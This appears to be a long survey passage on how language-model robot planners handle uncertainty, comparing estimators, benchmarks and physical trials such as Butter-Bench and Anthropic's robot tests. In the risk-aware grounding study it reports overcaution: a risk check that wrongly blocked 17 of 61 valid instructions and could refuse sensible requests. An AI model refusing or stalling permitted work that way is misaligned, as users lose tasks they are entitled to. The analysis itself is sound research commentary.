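With a tenth of the weight in every cell, the estimate would be almost the same, at 0.50, but the standard deviation of the estimated share of matches would be 0.27 instead of 0.13. Zhang and colleagues separate these two sources of doubt. Mixed results among many similar entries show that the model often fails on such objects, and a lack of similar entries shows that the object is unfamiliar. A final step adjusts the estimates to match observed frequencies. Without it, the estimates ranked objects well but were wrong as probabilities.

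On RefCOCO, a set of photographs with phrases that each describe one object, the method raised the accuracy of Molmo, an open vision-language model, only from 78.3 to 79.6 percent. The scores separated right matches from wrong ones much better, with that measure rising from 69.5 to 80.9 out of 100. Checking five altered copies of each image instead did slightly better on both measures (81.4 and 82.5), and combining the two methods did best (82.6 and 88.3). So a model's own signals share its biases but still contain useful information, and the record adds information they lack.

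### Ask, confirm, clear or grasp

The robot keeps a probability for each object. It can ask an open question, ask whether a particular object is wanted, move an obstacle, or grasp an object. A planner looks up to three actions ahead. Grasping a wanted object earns 5 points and grasping an unwanted one loses 5. Each question loses 2 points, and moving an obstacle that blocks $k$ possible targets earns $3k$.

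For a single unblocked object with probability $p$ of being wanted, grasping is worth $10p - 5$ on average. Asking first is worth $5p - 2$, since the robot grasps only after a yes, and leaving the object alone is worth 0. The robot should ask only when $p$ is between 0.4 and 0.6. Above 0.6 it should grasp, even if it has a 35 percent chance of being wrong.

These weights are the same for every mistake, although Zhang and colleagues introduce their work with the danger of confusing disinfectant with hairspray. If the penalty for that mistake were 50 points, the robot should ask at any probability between 0.4 and 0.96.

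Repeated views of the same scene aren't independent evidence, so Zhang and colleagues combine them with a moving average. If two nearly identical images each give a probability of 0.8, the combined probability is still 0.8.

### Seventy objects on a real table

The physical trials used a Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm. Five scenes had scattered objects, and five had stacked or touching objects, so that some blocked others. Each of the ten scenes had seven household objects, for 70 trials per method. The instructions were deliberately vague and covered whole categories, such as all the medical objects. A person answered the robot's questions, and the researchers assumed that the answers were reliable.

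Three versions used the outside estimator. One used the planner that looks ahead, and Qwen2.5-VL wrote its questions. The other two used a simple threshold to decide when to ask. One of these got its questions from Qwen and the other from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025. In two other versions, GPT-5.1 made the decisions without the estimator, either end to end or with the researchers' own perception system.

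Zhang and colleagues sorted the failures into four types. The last column shows the number of successes these counts imply, assuming one failure per failed trial.

| Method | Wrong object for the instruction | Detection | Grasping | Blocked object | Implied successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimator, planner, Qwen questions | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 60 of 70 (86%) |
| Estimator, threshold, Qwen questions | 9 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 59 of 70 (84%) |
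| Estimator, threshold, GPT-5.1 questions | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 68 of 70 (97%) |
| GPT-5.1 with the researchers' perception | 28 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 39 of 70 (56%) |
| GPT-5.1 alone | 26 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 41 of 70 (59%) |

Across the two kinds of scene, the versions with the estimator did significantly better than the other two (p < 0.001). That test treats the 70 objects as independent, but seven objects share each scene, instruction and conversation. If results within a scene had a moderate correlation of 0.3, the 70 trials would be equivalent to about 25 independent ones, and the gap between 60 and 41 successes would have a p-value of about 0.03. The advantage is probably real, but less certain than the published p-value suggests.

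Looking ahead barely helped, with 60 successes against 59 for the threshold version. Better questions helped more, and using GPT-5.1's questions raised the threshold version from 59 successes to 68. GPT-5.1 did best when it wrote the questions and worst when it decided when to ask them.

### Early commitment or mistaken perception

GPT-5.1 did no better with the researchers' perception system than without it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.1's main fault was committing to an action too early, not perception. The failure counts partly support this, since detectors and grippers caused few failures, and the robot got most objects right with the same perception system when the estimator controlled the questions.

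The largest error category, choosing the wrong object for the instruction, combines perception failures with committing to a choice too early. The robot may take disinfectant because the vision model labels it hairspray, or it may hear "medical objects" and take the vitamins without asking whether they count.

Access to the perception system also didn't give GPT-5.1 perfect perception. It received the system's matches without the estimates of their reliability. The result could mean that the planner ignores uncertainty, or that it lacked the information needed to identify unreliable matches.

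The prompts also differed. GPT-5.1 on its own could remove an object from consideration, but the prompt for the version with better perception allowed only picking up, asking and ending the task. That prompt also includes an example labeled as having no target, in which the model answers by picking up an object. This could encourage early commitment.

A cleaner test would add two versions with identical prompts, one that gives GPT-5.1 the true name of every object and one that gives it the estimator's probabilities. Errors that remained with true names would come from vague instructions and early commitment. If the probabilities improved its performance, that would show that GPT-5.1 can use them. The existing trials show only that explicit uncertainty helped the whole system, not why GPT-5.1 failed without it.

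### Checking whether a step worked

After a grasp, the robot has to judge whether it holds the object. Inner Monologue gave its planner only a yes or no, which was sometimes wrong. In *Evaluating Uncertainty-based Failure Detection for Closed-Loop LLM Planners* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2024), the detector also reports its confidence, and a person decides the doubtful cases. The paper compares three measures of confidence, using the 2023 vision-language model LLaVA on 142 images of robot actions, 72 of which show successes.

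In one prompt, the model had to judge whether the image matched the expected result. In another, it had to describe where the objects were before answering, and in a third, it had to choose the next step from a list. Each score below is an average of the model's accuracy as more and more of its least certain answers are excluded. If the model's confidence contained no information about whether its answers were correct, each score would roughly equal its accuracy on all the answers.

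| Prompt | Plain accuracy | Token probability | Entropy | Self-reported confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with the expected result | 57.5% | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Describe positions first | 66.0% | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Choose the next step | 29.2% | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible answers. When the only options are "yes" and "no", it ranks answers in the same order as the probability of the chosen answer, so the first two rows have identical scores. Both measures helped, but the gain was only 0.02 for the most accurate prompt. Self-reported confidence did worse than no information, and the model gave a usable figure in only 46 to 69 percent of cases.

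Zheng and colleagues then tested a physical arm on three tasks while people moved objects or got in the way. Without feedback, the arm never succeeded. Its success rate averaged 23 percent when GPT-4V judged each step and 30 percent when LLaVA did. The average rose to 73 percent when a person took over the checks where LLaVA's entropy was above a threshold, which were 22 to 32 percent of all checks.

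Filtering out doubtful answers can't explain the whole improvement. On the drawer-opening task, LLaVA alone was right in 25.8 percent of its checks. With help available, it decided 78 percent of the checks itself and got 76 percent of those right, so its own correct answers made up about 59 percent of all checks. Filtering alone can't raise that share above 25.8 percent. Either the two systems faced different situations, perhaps because a person's correct answers kept the arm out of confusing states, or the difference came from a small number of runs.

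Newer work extends the problem to vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions directly into movements. *CalVLA* (2026) explains that such a model can stay confident after a missed grasp because training it to imitate demonstrations doesn't teach it whether its own attempts succeed. The method trains the model's confidence on the outcomes of attempts, so that failed attempts score lower than successful ones at a similar point in the task. *VLAConf* (2026) scores how closely an attempt resembles successful demonstrations, then uses outcomes in a separate step to turn that score into a probability. Like the record of past answers, both methods base confidence on what actually happened. *CalVLA* also warns that ranking failures below successes doesn't make the confidence calibrated or show that a recovery attempt would work.

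### Instructions that don't fit the map

Sometimes the robot's map of the home is clear but the instruction doesn't match it. *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (Sobczak, Keleşoğlu and Nowak, 2026) has a language model score each instruction from 0 to 1 on three risks before planning starts. Ambiguity covers requests like "go to the chair" in a home with several chairs. Hallucination here means the person names something that isn't on the map, such as a piano. Semantic conflict covers requests that name a real object in the wrong place, such as a refrigerator in the bedroom.

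Fixed rules turn the scores into a decision. The robot rejects the instruction if hallucination exceeds 0.80 or conflict exceeds 0.85, and asks for clarification if ambiguity exceeds 0.40. Otherwise it uses a weighted average of the scores, executing the instruction at 0.30 or below, rejecting it above 0.70, and asking for clarification in between. The separate limits are necessary because one high score can still produce a low average. If an instruction refers to a piano that isn't there and scores 0.9 for hallucination and zero on everything else, the average is only 0.36, so the robot would ask a pointless question instead of refusing.

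Sobczak and colleagues tested this on 206 instructions for a simulated apartment, using GPT-5.4-mini as the language model throughout. They compared it with a simple planner that received a list of objects without positions, and with a planner that could look things up on the map.

| Instructions (number) | Simple planner | Planner with map tools | Risk scores before planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One target, right decision (34) | 97.1% | 100% | 91.2% |
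| Several targets, right decision (61) | 93.4% | 78.7% | 72.1% |
| Several targets, right plan (61) | 80.3% | 65.6% | 42.6% |
| Ambiguous (41) | 78.0% | 58.5% | 87.8% |
| Object not on the map (40) | 67.5% | 92.5% | 82.5% |
| Conflict with the map (30) | 86.7% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| All decisions (206) | 85.0% | 82.0% | 84.0% |

The risk scores caught more ambiguous and conflicting instructions than any other method, but their lead over the simple planner was four of the 41 ambiguous instructions and three of the 30 conflicting ones. Overall, the simple planner made two more correct decisions.

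Sobczak and colleagues attribute the drop on tasks with several targets to caution, but the new system also planned worse than the planner with map tools when it did act. Its risk check wrongly stopped 17 of the 61 instructions, and another 18 went ahead with a wrong plan. It got 26 right out of the 44 it carried out, compared with 40 out of 48 for the planner with map tools.

The apartment map was assumed to be correct. If a real robot's detector missed the piano, the map would omit it, and a high hallucination score would then lead the robot to refuse a sensible request. The three scores can't detect errors in the map because they measure only how well an instruction fits it.

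### Assumptions about hidden objects and partners

An estimator that scores visible objects can't help a robot find a loaf of bread in a room it hasn't entered. Language models fill such gaps with assumptions, often without comparing them. *From Assumptions to Actions* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2026) presents Planner-Composer-Evaluator, a system that makes these assumptions explicit for simulated agents that share a household task, see only part of the home and can message each other.

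The planner, a language model, proposes an action and explains why. The composer turns the assumptions in that explanation into a decision tree up to three levels deep. Each branch makes one assumption true or false, such as "the bread is in the kitchen" or "my partner has already searched there", and each path ends in an action. The evaluator then scores every path:

$$U = L \cdot G - \lambda C$$

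Here $L$ is the estimated likelihood that the path's assumptions hold, $G$ is how much the action would help if they do, and $C$ is the cost of walking or talking. In one recorded case, the planner proposed searching a bedroom the agent had already searched. The evaluator gave that path a low likelihood, and the agent went to the unexplored kitchen.

The rule scores paths separately, so it can undervalue an action that suits several situations. Suppose checking the kitchen is best on two paths, each with a likelihood of 0.3 and a gain of 0.9, while messaging the partner is best on one path with a likelihood of 0.4 and a gain of 0.8. If every action carries a penalty of 0.1, the kitchen paths score 0.17 each and the message scores 0.22, so the rule picks the message. But the agent should check the kitchen, because combining its two paths and subtracting the penalty once gives 0.44.

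Seo and colleagues tested the system on two benchmarks. On the first, two agents using GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, finished household tasks in an average of 42.8 steps, compared with 46.8 for the best of four rival systems. They sent 1.7 messages per task, compared with 6.0. On the second, where agents carry objects through a larger home, they delivered 87.5 percent of the objects, compared with 81.3 percent. The system also led with two open models, by smaller margins in some cases.

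The likelihoods are still a language model's guesses. Four experts scored the same paths from 1 to 5, and the evaluator's likelihoods differed from theirs by 0.91 points on average. Always answering 3 would give an average difference of 1.2 if the experts used the whole scale evenly, and less if they favoured the middle, so 0.91 is weak support for Seo and colleagues' description of the agreement as strong. Experts judged 80.6 percent of the composer's assumptions valid. Paths that contained an invalid assumption got an average likelihood of 2.85, only slightly below the 3.28 for the others.

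### What it costs to keep track

On the Fetch robot, a full round of visual processing took 5 to 10 seconds after each grasp, using three large graphics processors. Calls to the large vision-language models took most of that time, while estimating uncertainty by looking up similar labelled entries ran in close to real time. Checking five altered images instead would avoid the need for labelled entries, but it would multiply the slow model calls.

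The record of past answers needs labels instead. Zhang and colleagues found that it still worked with 3 percent of their data, about 1,000 images. Labelling that many would take about four hours at the speed Ren and colleagues labelled single steps for KnowNo. The images have to resemble the robot's surroundings, though. When Zhang and colleagues used a record from robot scenes to score Molmo on ordinary photographs, the gain disappeared, and accuracy was 77.5 percent with the record and 78.3 percent without it. The Fetch trials used only public datasets, so a new robot doesn't always need its own labels.

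Explicit reasoning about hidden objects uses more computation. The full system of Seo and colleagues took an average of 42.8 steps per task, compared with 46.7 for its planner alone, but used 66 percent more tokens. Sending messages also takes time. When 12 people worked with the agent, tasks took 72 steps with selective messages, 76 with none, and 114 when the agent had to send a message before every physical action.

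Both robot-arm studies paired an uncertainty estimate with a person who could correct the robot, so their gains come partly from knowing when to ask and partly from getting an answer. Zhang and colleagues separated these effects in a simulated test where each method could ask the same number of questions about which objects a person wanted. Their estimator beat the other methods at every number of questions, while ordering questions by the vision-language model's stated confidence did little better than ordering them at random. Applying conformal prediction to those confidence scores barely improved the share of wanted objects found, partly because the model gave many objects a score of zero and the method then filled the remaining places at random.

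## Error counts from benchmarks and from newer models directing robots

The Fetch trials couldn't show how often GPT-5.1 misread an object and how often it acted too soon, and SayCan's breakdown of errors covered only about 16 wrong plans. One way to separate the causes is to give the planner a complete and correct description of the home, so that no error can come from a camera or a gripper. Tests that make the model interpret images or drive a robot are more realistic but mix the causes together.

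### A planner with perfect information

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Agent Interface*, took household tasks from two simulators. The 338 VirtualHome instructions need 8.8 actions on average, and the 100 tasks from BEHAVIOR, a simulator with longer chores, need 14.6. The language model receives the objects and their states as symbols, for example that a rag is on a window and the fridge is stained. The benchmark divides planning into four modules:

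1. Goal interpretation turns an instruction into formal conditions. "Clean the fridge" becomes "the fridge is not stained".
2. Subgoal decomposition lists the states to pass through. The cloth is wet, then the robot holds it, then the robot is next to the fridge, then the fridge is clean.
3. Action sequencing lists the actions themselves.
4. Transition modelling states what each action requires and changes, so that a conventional planner can use it. Brushing teeth, for instance, requires holding the toothbrush.

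The language model does one of these jobs at a time, and correct data or conventional software does the rest. The goals use linear temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must be true and in what order.

The simulator then runs each list of actions and sorts the errors. The model may have invented an object or action, left out a necessary step, put steps in the wrong order, or used an object in a way it doesn't allow. A plan can also run to the end without reaching the goal. These are the 2024 results for action sequencing on BEHAVIOR, as percentages of its 100 tasks:

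| Model | Goal reached | Plan ran to the end | Missing step | Wrong order | Invented object or action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 34 | 42 | 38 | 15 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 47 | 53 | 36 | 9 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 69 | 25 | 5 | 0 |
| o1-preview | 81 | 91 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o produced 47 plans that could not run, 36 of them because a step was missing. Typically, the plan left out opening a box before taking something from it, or standing up before walking. People rarely mention such steps, so they seldom appear in text. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, avoided most of these errors. But it reached the goal less often than GPT-4o on VirtualHome (65 against 72 percent), partly because 11.5 percent of its plans contained invented names.

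Models also misjudged what the person wanted. For "serve a meal", every model put the chicken on the table instead of on a plate, following how people talk about serving chicken rather than how they do it. On VirtualHome, o1-preview found 65 percent of the correct goal conditions, but only 32 percent of the conditions it listed were correct. Models often listed intermediate steps as part of the goal, such as an open freezer for "drink".

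Writing subgoals instead of actions didn't make planning easier. On BEHAVIOR, o1-preview succeeded on about 60 percent of tasks when it wrote subgoals and 81 percent when it wrote actions, even though the simulator searched for the actions connecting the subgoals.

### Newer scores on the same benchmark

In *LLM-Based Control for Simulated Physical Reasoning*, Demirhan and Zadrozny (2026) used their entry to a 2025 competition based on the benchmark to study reliability. They used GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini without further training and came 18th out of 50 teams. They distinguish structural failures, such as a missing field in the output, from grounding failures, such as a plausible name for an object that the simulator doesn't contain.

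Their program detected structural failures and requested a new answer. It did not do this for grounding failures, so a wrong object name in the goal could persist through the subgoals and actions. A simple check against the simulator's list of objects would have caught many of these errors, but only because that list is complete, whereas a real robot's list may not be.

The table compares their scores with those of the best 2024 model and with the best scores in the competition, which came from Qwen3 models that another team trained for these tasks. Goal scores measure overlap with the reference goal, and the others are success rates.

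| System | Goal, BEHAVIOR | Subgoals, BEHAVIOR | Actions, BEHAVIOR | Goal, VirtualHome | Subgoals, VirtualHome | Actions, VirtualHome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (2024) | 81.6 | 60.0 | 81.0 | 42.7 | 89.4 | 65.2 |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini | 78.7 | 49.0 | 75.0 | 22.1 | 61.8 | 68.9 |
| Trained Qwen3 | 99.6 | 97.0 | 98.0 | 65.4 | 78.7 | 82.6 |

The trained models nearly solved BEHAVIOR, so the 2024 error rates on it don't represent the best that language-model planners can do. Comparisons across the rows are approximate because the 2024 evaluation and the competition may have differed in ways that affect the scores.

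*ReCAPA* (2026) reports scores of 84.8 for goals, 53.0 for subgoals and 77.0 for actions on BEHAVIOR, and describes them as better than those of o1-preview and Claude 4. In the 2024 figures, o1-preview scored higher on subgoals and actions, so the claim about o1-preview holds only for goals unless the newer evaluation tested it differently.

Some plans run without an error but miss the goal, and these failures are harder to notice. Demirhan and Zadrozny treat running to the end as a stricter test than reaching the goal, but more of their plans ran than succeeded, as the 2024 definitions imply. With VirtualHome subgoals, 79.5 percent of plans ran and 61.8 percent reached the goal. For the 17.7 percent that ran but missed the goal, a robot's planner would receive a success signal for every action even though the task was not done.

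### Goals that look complete

An incomplete goal is especially hard to notice because it is still well formed. *Generate-then-Rank* (Lei and Liang, 2026) gives the example "wash dishes with dishwasher". The reference goal has five conditions: the dishwasher is closed, it is switched on, and the plate, cup and dish soap are each "on" it. If a model leaves out the soap condition, the plan can run without error and wash the dishes without soap.

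The benchmark scores this with F1, which counts correct conditions ($TP$), wrong extra ones ($FP$) and missing ones ($FN$):

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Leaving out the soap gives a score of 8/9, or 0.89. The score also reflects the benchmark's conventions. A model that put the plate inside the dishwasher would probably lose points, although a person would call that correct. Some of the gain from training on these tasks comes from learning what the annotators wrote, which wouldn't help a robot in a kitchen.

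Lei and Liang had a trained 7-billion-parameter model write nine versions of this goal, three of them distinct. The version that took the most probable token at every step left out the soap. Its tokens had an average probability of 98.29 percent, against 98.58 percent for the complete goal, so scoring whole goals picked the right one by 0.29 points. Further training on the model's own better and worse answers widened the gap to 0.34 points. This is a single example, but it shows why a high token probability is poor evidence that a goal is complete. Disagreement among the nine versions would be a better reason to check, but a planner that receives only the winning version has no record of it.

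Sampling more answers doesn't always help. *Structured Self-Consistency* (2026) tested a method based on agreement between samples on VirtualHome, using two 7-billion-parameter models. Action sequencing improved from 14 to 33 percent for OpenPangu-7B and from 32 to 36 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. But the share of Qwen's goal conditions that were correct dropped from 49 to 18 percent.

### When the planner has to find things

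Performance drops when the model has to discover the state of the home. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ET-Plan-Bench*, had GPT-4 choose actions step by step in simulated homes, with feedback from the simulator. GPT-4 found an object in 91 percent of tasks when it had a map of the large furniture, and in 79 percent without the map. If the object also had to be in a particular place, such as a box on a wall shelf, the rate was 63 percent, and it fell to 55 percent if the object was far from the starting point. For tasks that included moving the object, adding such a condition lowered success from 74 to 50 percent. These results are for a 2024 model, but the same model did all the tasks, so the drops come from the hidden information and the extra conditions.

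Han, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Before We Trust Them*, tested newer models with both text and images, 100 times on each task. In the text version, the model had to draw a path across a grid of symbols without crossing obstacles. GPT-4o solved the easy grid 80 percent of the time and never solved the two harder ones. GPT-5 solved all three every time. On a grid where the goal could be reached only through unknown cells, GPT-5 succeeded in 93 percent of runs. The model was correct if it assumed that an unknown cell was passable and crossed it, or if it assumed that the cell was impassable and concluded that no path existed. Some failures were diagonal moves, which the rules prohibited.

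The image version used five frames from a short walk, and the model had to tell which way the camera had turned. GPT-5 was correct 64 percent of the time, and the other three commercial models scored between 50 and 53 percent, about the same as guessing. The models tended to answer "right". GPT-5 did better, at 92 percent, when it only had to choose which of two images was missing from the sequence. A planner with perfect results on symbolic maps can therefore still misjudge its own turns from images.

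The best-known case from this study uses no images. The prompt describes a fire and what lies in four directions. In the easy version, every model chose the exit every time. The hard version also mentions important thesis documents elsewhere in the building. Given that version, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the exit 67 times out of 100, the documents 32 times and a server room once. GPT-5 and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash still chose the exit every time.

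The 67 percent describes repeated answers to one prompt. It shows a large uncertainty that can't be seen from a single answer, but it doesn't estimate how often the model would fail in real fires. If a robot drew five answers and took the majority, it would choose the exit about 80 percent of the time, and a split among the answers would give it a reason to stop and check the choice. But the answers wouldn't split if the model were consistently wrong.

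### Passing the butter

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), from the company Andon Labs, tested language models on a physical robot simple enough that low-level control was hardly an issue. The small wheeled robot had a camera, a laser scanner and a map. The language model could drive and rotate it, take photos, navigate to coordinates and exchange messages with people. Three people did the same tasks through a web interface, without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand.

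Each of six models made five attempts at each task. The averages here are across the six models.

| Task | Average of the models | Best model | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages near the exit | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package contains the butter | 43% | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the user has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the user confirms picking up the butter | 10% | 20% | 67% |
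| Split a long route into drives of at most 4 metres | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| Deliver the butter from start to finish | 27% | 40% | 100% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall score of the models, succeeding 12 times in 30 (40 percent), against 95 percent for the humans. The gap between models and people is too large to be chance, although the human figures come from only a few runs. The order of the models is uncertain, since GPT-5 succeeded 9 times.

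In several failures, the models acted before the situation was clear. In one run, Grok 4 announced the delivery and returned to its dock six seconds later. When the user wasn't at the place marked on the map, no model noticed and asked where the user had gone. The map was out of date, so the robot needed to treat the user's stored location as uncertain.

The scoring doesn't always reward such caution. Claude Opus 4.1 correctly suspected that a paper bag held the butter and turned to get a better view. It overshot, got lost and gave up, which counted as a failure just like a confident wrong answer. Sharrock and colleagues note that gathering more information is generally desirable. The second look was sensible here, but the robot couldn't carry it out.

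Models also planned straight routes through walls. Opus 4.1 scored 60 percent on the route task, but Sharrock and colleagues attribute this to luck, because failed attempts sometimes made the robot drift around the right corner. One model approached some stairs to photograph them as a warning and drove off the edge.

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained specifically to reason about physical tasks, scored 27 percent, lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is only weak evidence that such training doesn't help, because the difference was 8 successes against 12, and because Robotics-ER may be based on the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, since the two ran at similar speeds.

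### Anthropic's robot tests

The broadest comparison of model generations comes from Anthropic. In *Claude plays robotics* (July 2026), Berman, Ilie and colleagues tested a range of models on simulated arms, a four-legged robot, a humanoid and simple balancing problems. Claude Mythos Preview had a composite score of 0.389, compared with 0.115 for Claude Opus 4. The composite is a normalised average over very different tasks, so 0.389 doesn't mean the model completed 39 percent of them, and there is no human baseline for comparison.

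It also leaves out the eleven navigation tasks, in which the model sends speed and turning commands to a trained walking controller. These tasks are the closest to the job of a high-level policy. Mythos Preview scored 54 out of 100 on them with the most reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 40 however much it reasoned. The model could usually complete simple searches, but not tasks that required it to keep track of its position for a long time.

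In one open-loop navigation task, the model saw a map of an L-shaped corridor and had to write every command in advance. Most models struggled without practice, and Mythos Preview did well after one practice run. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 succeeded even after 20 practice runs.

The team also tried some tasks on a physical four-legged robot. In one, it had to turn around, find a table marked with a blue X about 25 feet away, and walk to within a metre of it. The most common failure was stopping too far away. Grok 4.1 Fast steered the robot toward the table's reflection in a glass door until people stopped it. No model completed a loop around the office corridors using vision alone. Some steered the robot past an opening, and others acted as if it had already turned into the next corridor.

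Berman and colleagues tested passing perception to a planner as text, as Socratic Models does. They replaced the camera images with detailed descriptions by Gemini 3.1, then compared progress with and without the images. Older Claude models did better with the text. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse because the descriptions left out spatial details that these models could get from the images. Text was therefore a reasonable choice when planners interpreted images poorly, but it now slightly limits the more capable ones.

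### A planner and executor with a text interface

*Agentic AI for Robot Control* (Lima, Vinci and colleagues, 2026), a study from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, shows how a text-based planner behaves over a long task. The researchers connected OpenAI's o3 to a physical one-armed robot and to a farm robot tested only in simulation. The model receives facts such as "the multimeter is on table 1", chooses one skill at a time, and gets back a short message that reports success or the reason for failure. The researchers found this message essential because without it the model may invent a plausible but wrong cause for a failure.

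These trials have no success rates, so they show which failures can happen but not how often. In one, the instruction was to pick "any tool I can use to screw with". The robot chose a screwdriver over a power drill because the screwdriver was lighter, although the prompt stated that it was harder to grasp. The arm would have hit the table, so a person pressed the emergency stop. The planner waited, then switched to the drill at the person's request.

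In other runs the robot put objects down without checking for free space, and once it relied on an old view of the table. The box fitted only because the table still had plenty of room. The planner was also supposed to check regularly for events such as an emergency stop or a new request, but it did so irregularly, sometimes several times in a row. Repeated changes to the prompt didn't fix this.

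Sometimes o3 explained how to do a task and then did nothing. Lima and colleagues added a second language model that reads the log and can tell the planner to continue. This second model also has to recognise when the planner should stop, for example after repeated failures. The planner could decline some requests, which most of the 2022 systems had no way to do. When someone asked the farm robot to fly to Paris, the planner refused and explained why. But after it refused to do a somersault, it offered driving patterns that the robot couldn't perform either.

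### What passes between planner and action model today

Many current systems, including Google's Gemini Robotics and Figure's Helix, pair a reasoning model with a vision-language-action model. According to Sharrock and colleagues, Figure used a 7-billion-parameter planner in 2025, far smaller than the strongest language models, because smaller models respond faster.

The main change since Socratic Models is that the planner usually receives the camera images directly, rather than a list of object names without the detector's confidence scores. However, the planner's uncertainty about the image stays inside the network, so other components can't use it unless the planner outputs it. Because the same network identifies a mug and decides whether to pick it up, it is also harder to tell afterwards whether an error came from the identification or the decision.

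| System | What the planner receives | What it sends | What comes back after a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socratic Models robot | Object names | A sentence for each step | Nothing |
| Gemini Robotics | Camera images | An instruction in words for each step | New images, from which the planner estimates success |
| Planner and executor of Lima and colleagues | Facts in words | A skill name and its parameters | A status message |
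| Anthropic's arm with an action model | Images, force readings and a proposed movement | The movement, accepted, changed or replaced | New images and force readings |

Text is still a common way to send subgoals, though the survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) also lists programs, constraints and callable skills. In *ETA* (2026), a program checks each command and its prerequisites before the robot acts, then returns a receipt, which the planner reads together with a new observation. The receipt is more useful than the model's own guess because it is evidence of what happened, but it doesn't give the probability that the mug is in the gripper.

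Little information about confidence passes between the planner and the action model in either direction. An instruction in words doesn't show how sure the planner is, so the action model can't slow down or look more closely in doubtful cases. In the other direction, *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) points out that current action models have no built-in measure of their uncertainty.

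Römer and colleagues propose a measure based on several copies of the same action model. Such models create a movement by starting from random noise and shifting it towards a usable action in small steps. If the copies would shift it in different directions, the training data probably didn't settle what to do. The score averages these disagreements:

$$u = \frac{1}{M(M-1)N}\sum_{i \neq j}\;\sum_{s}\frac{s}{1-s}\,\lVert v_i - v_j \rVert^2$$

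Here $M$ is the number of copies, $N$ is the number of steps, and $v_i$ is the direction that copy $i$ predicts. The variable $s$ runs from 0 for pure noise towards 1 for the finished movement. Disagreement has a weight of 1 at $s = 0.5$ and 9 at $s = 0.9$. The full method also averages over several random starting points. It detected failures with an accuracy 8 percentage points higher than existing methods. The score measures distance, so a planner would need calibration data to turn it into a probability of failure.

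In the Anthropic tests, every language model that supervised MolmoAct, an action model, did worse than MolmoAct alone on 40 familiar tasks. Mythos Preview overrode it too often. On three new tasks that MolmoAct couldn't do, the older Claude models and GPT-5.4 kept following its suggestions, and only Mythos Preview solved a substantial share. The supervisor had to infer from the images when to trust the action model. A calibrated confidence score might have helped it defer on the familiar tasks and step in on the new ones, though Berman and colleagues didn't test this.

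### Which tests can detect which failures

| Failure | Embodied Agent Interface | Butter-Bench | Anthropic's robot tests | Navigation diagnostic | Planner-and-executor trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented object | Yes, counted | Only in the logs | Only in the logs | In its text maps, as invalid symbols | Yes, if the skill rejects the name |
| Missing step | Yes, counted | Yes, for waiting | Not separately | No | Yes, by watching |
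| Wrong order | Yes, counted | Not separately | Yes, for visiting coloured targets | No | Yes, by watching |
| Early stopping | Only as an unmet goal | Yes | Yes | Yes, as an unfinished path | Yes |
| Misread scene | No | Yes | Yes | Only in its image tasks | Yes, by watching |
| Unnoticed skill failure | No, because valid actions always work | Partly, in navigation | Yes, for turns and drift | No | Partly, because skills report errors |

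No single column in the table is enough. The Embodied Agent Interface gives the cleanest counts of planning errors, but it can't detect the last two failures listed. The robot tests can, but their samples are small, and people often have to read logs or watch the robot to find the cause of a failure.

Benchmarks also differ in the feedback they give. Of the two used in *EmbodiExp* (2026), EmbodiedBench returns text stating whether an action was valid or why it failed, whereas VIGIL returns only new camera images. A planner could do well on EmbodiedBench without learning to recognise a failed grasp for itself. Anthropic's navigation suite tests this skill directly. In one task the robot turns less than the model commanded, and the model has to notice this in the next image and correct it.

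### What better models have fixed

Planning errors that models make despite having correct information have fallen the most. Missing steps on BEHAVIOR dropped from 36 percent with GPT-4o to 6 percent with o1-preview, and the trained Qwen3 models reached the goal in 98 percent of tasks. GPT-5 easily solved text maps that GPT-4o never solved. Newer Claude models also use images better and are better at detecting when an action model is failing.

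Newer models don't always do better, though. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than its predecessor in the fire scenario. Opus 4.7 was 24 points better than Opus 4.6 at correcting incomplete turns, but it scored 3 percent on a task with invisible walls, where Opus 4.6 had scored 15 percent.

In Anthropic's July 2026 tests, the strongest models still had trouble keeping track of their position over a long route and writing a long plan without feedback. Models also still stop too early, but in different ways. SayCan's language model chose "done" after bringing one drink, while newer models stop a few metres from the table or leave before the user has taken the butter. The models that failed to notice an absent user or wait for one were released in 2025, so those failures are weaker evidence about current models.

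More reasoning did little for most models in Anthropic's tests, but small pieces of exact information helped a lot. Adding a compass reading in degrees as text next to each image improved navigation for every model configuration. For the arm, Mythos Preview's success on a set of ten tasks rose from 6 to 32 percent when it could place a cursor on the image to get the name and distance of the object at that point. Labelled image overlays and depth maps made little difference, although they showed the same kind of information less directly.
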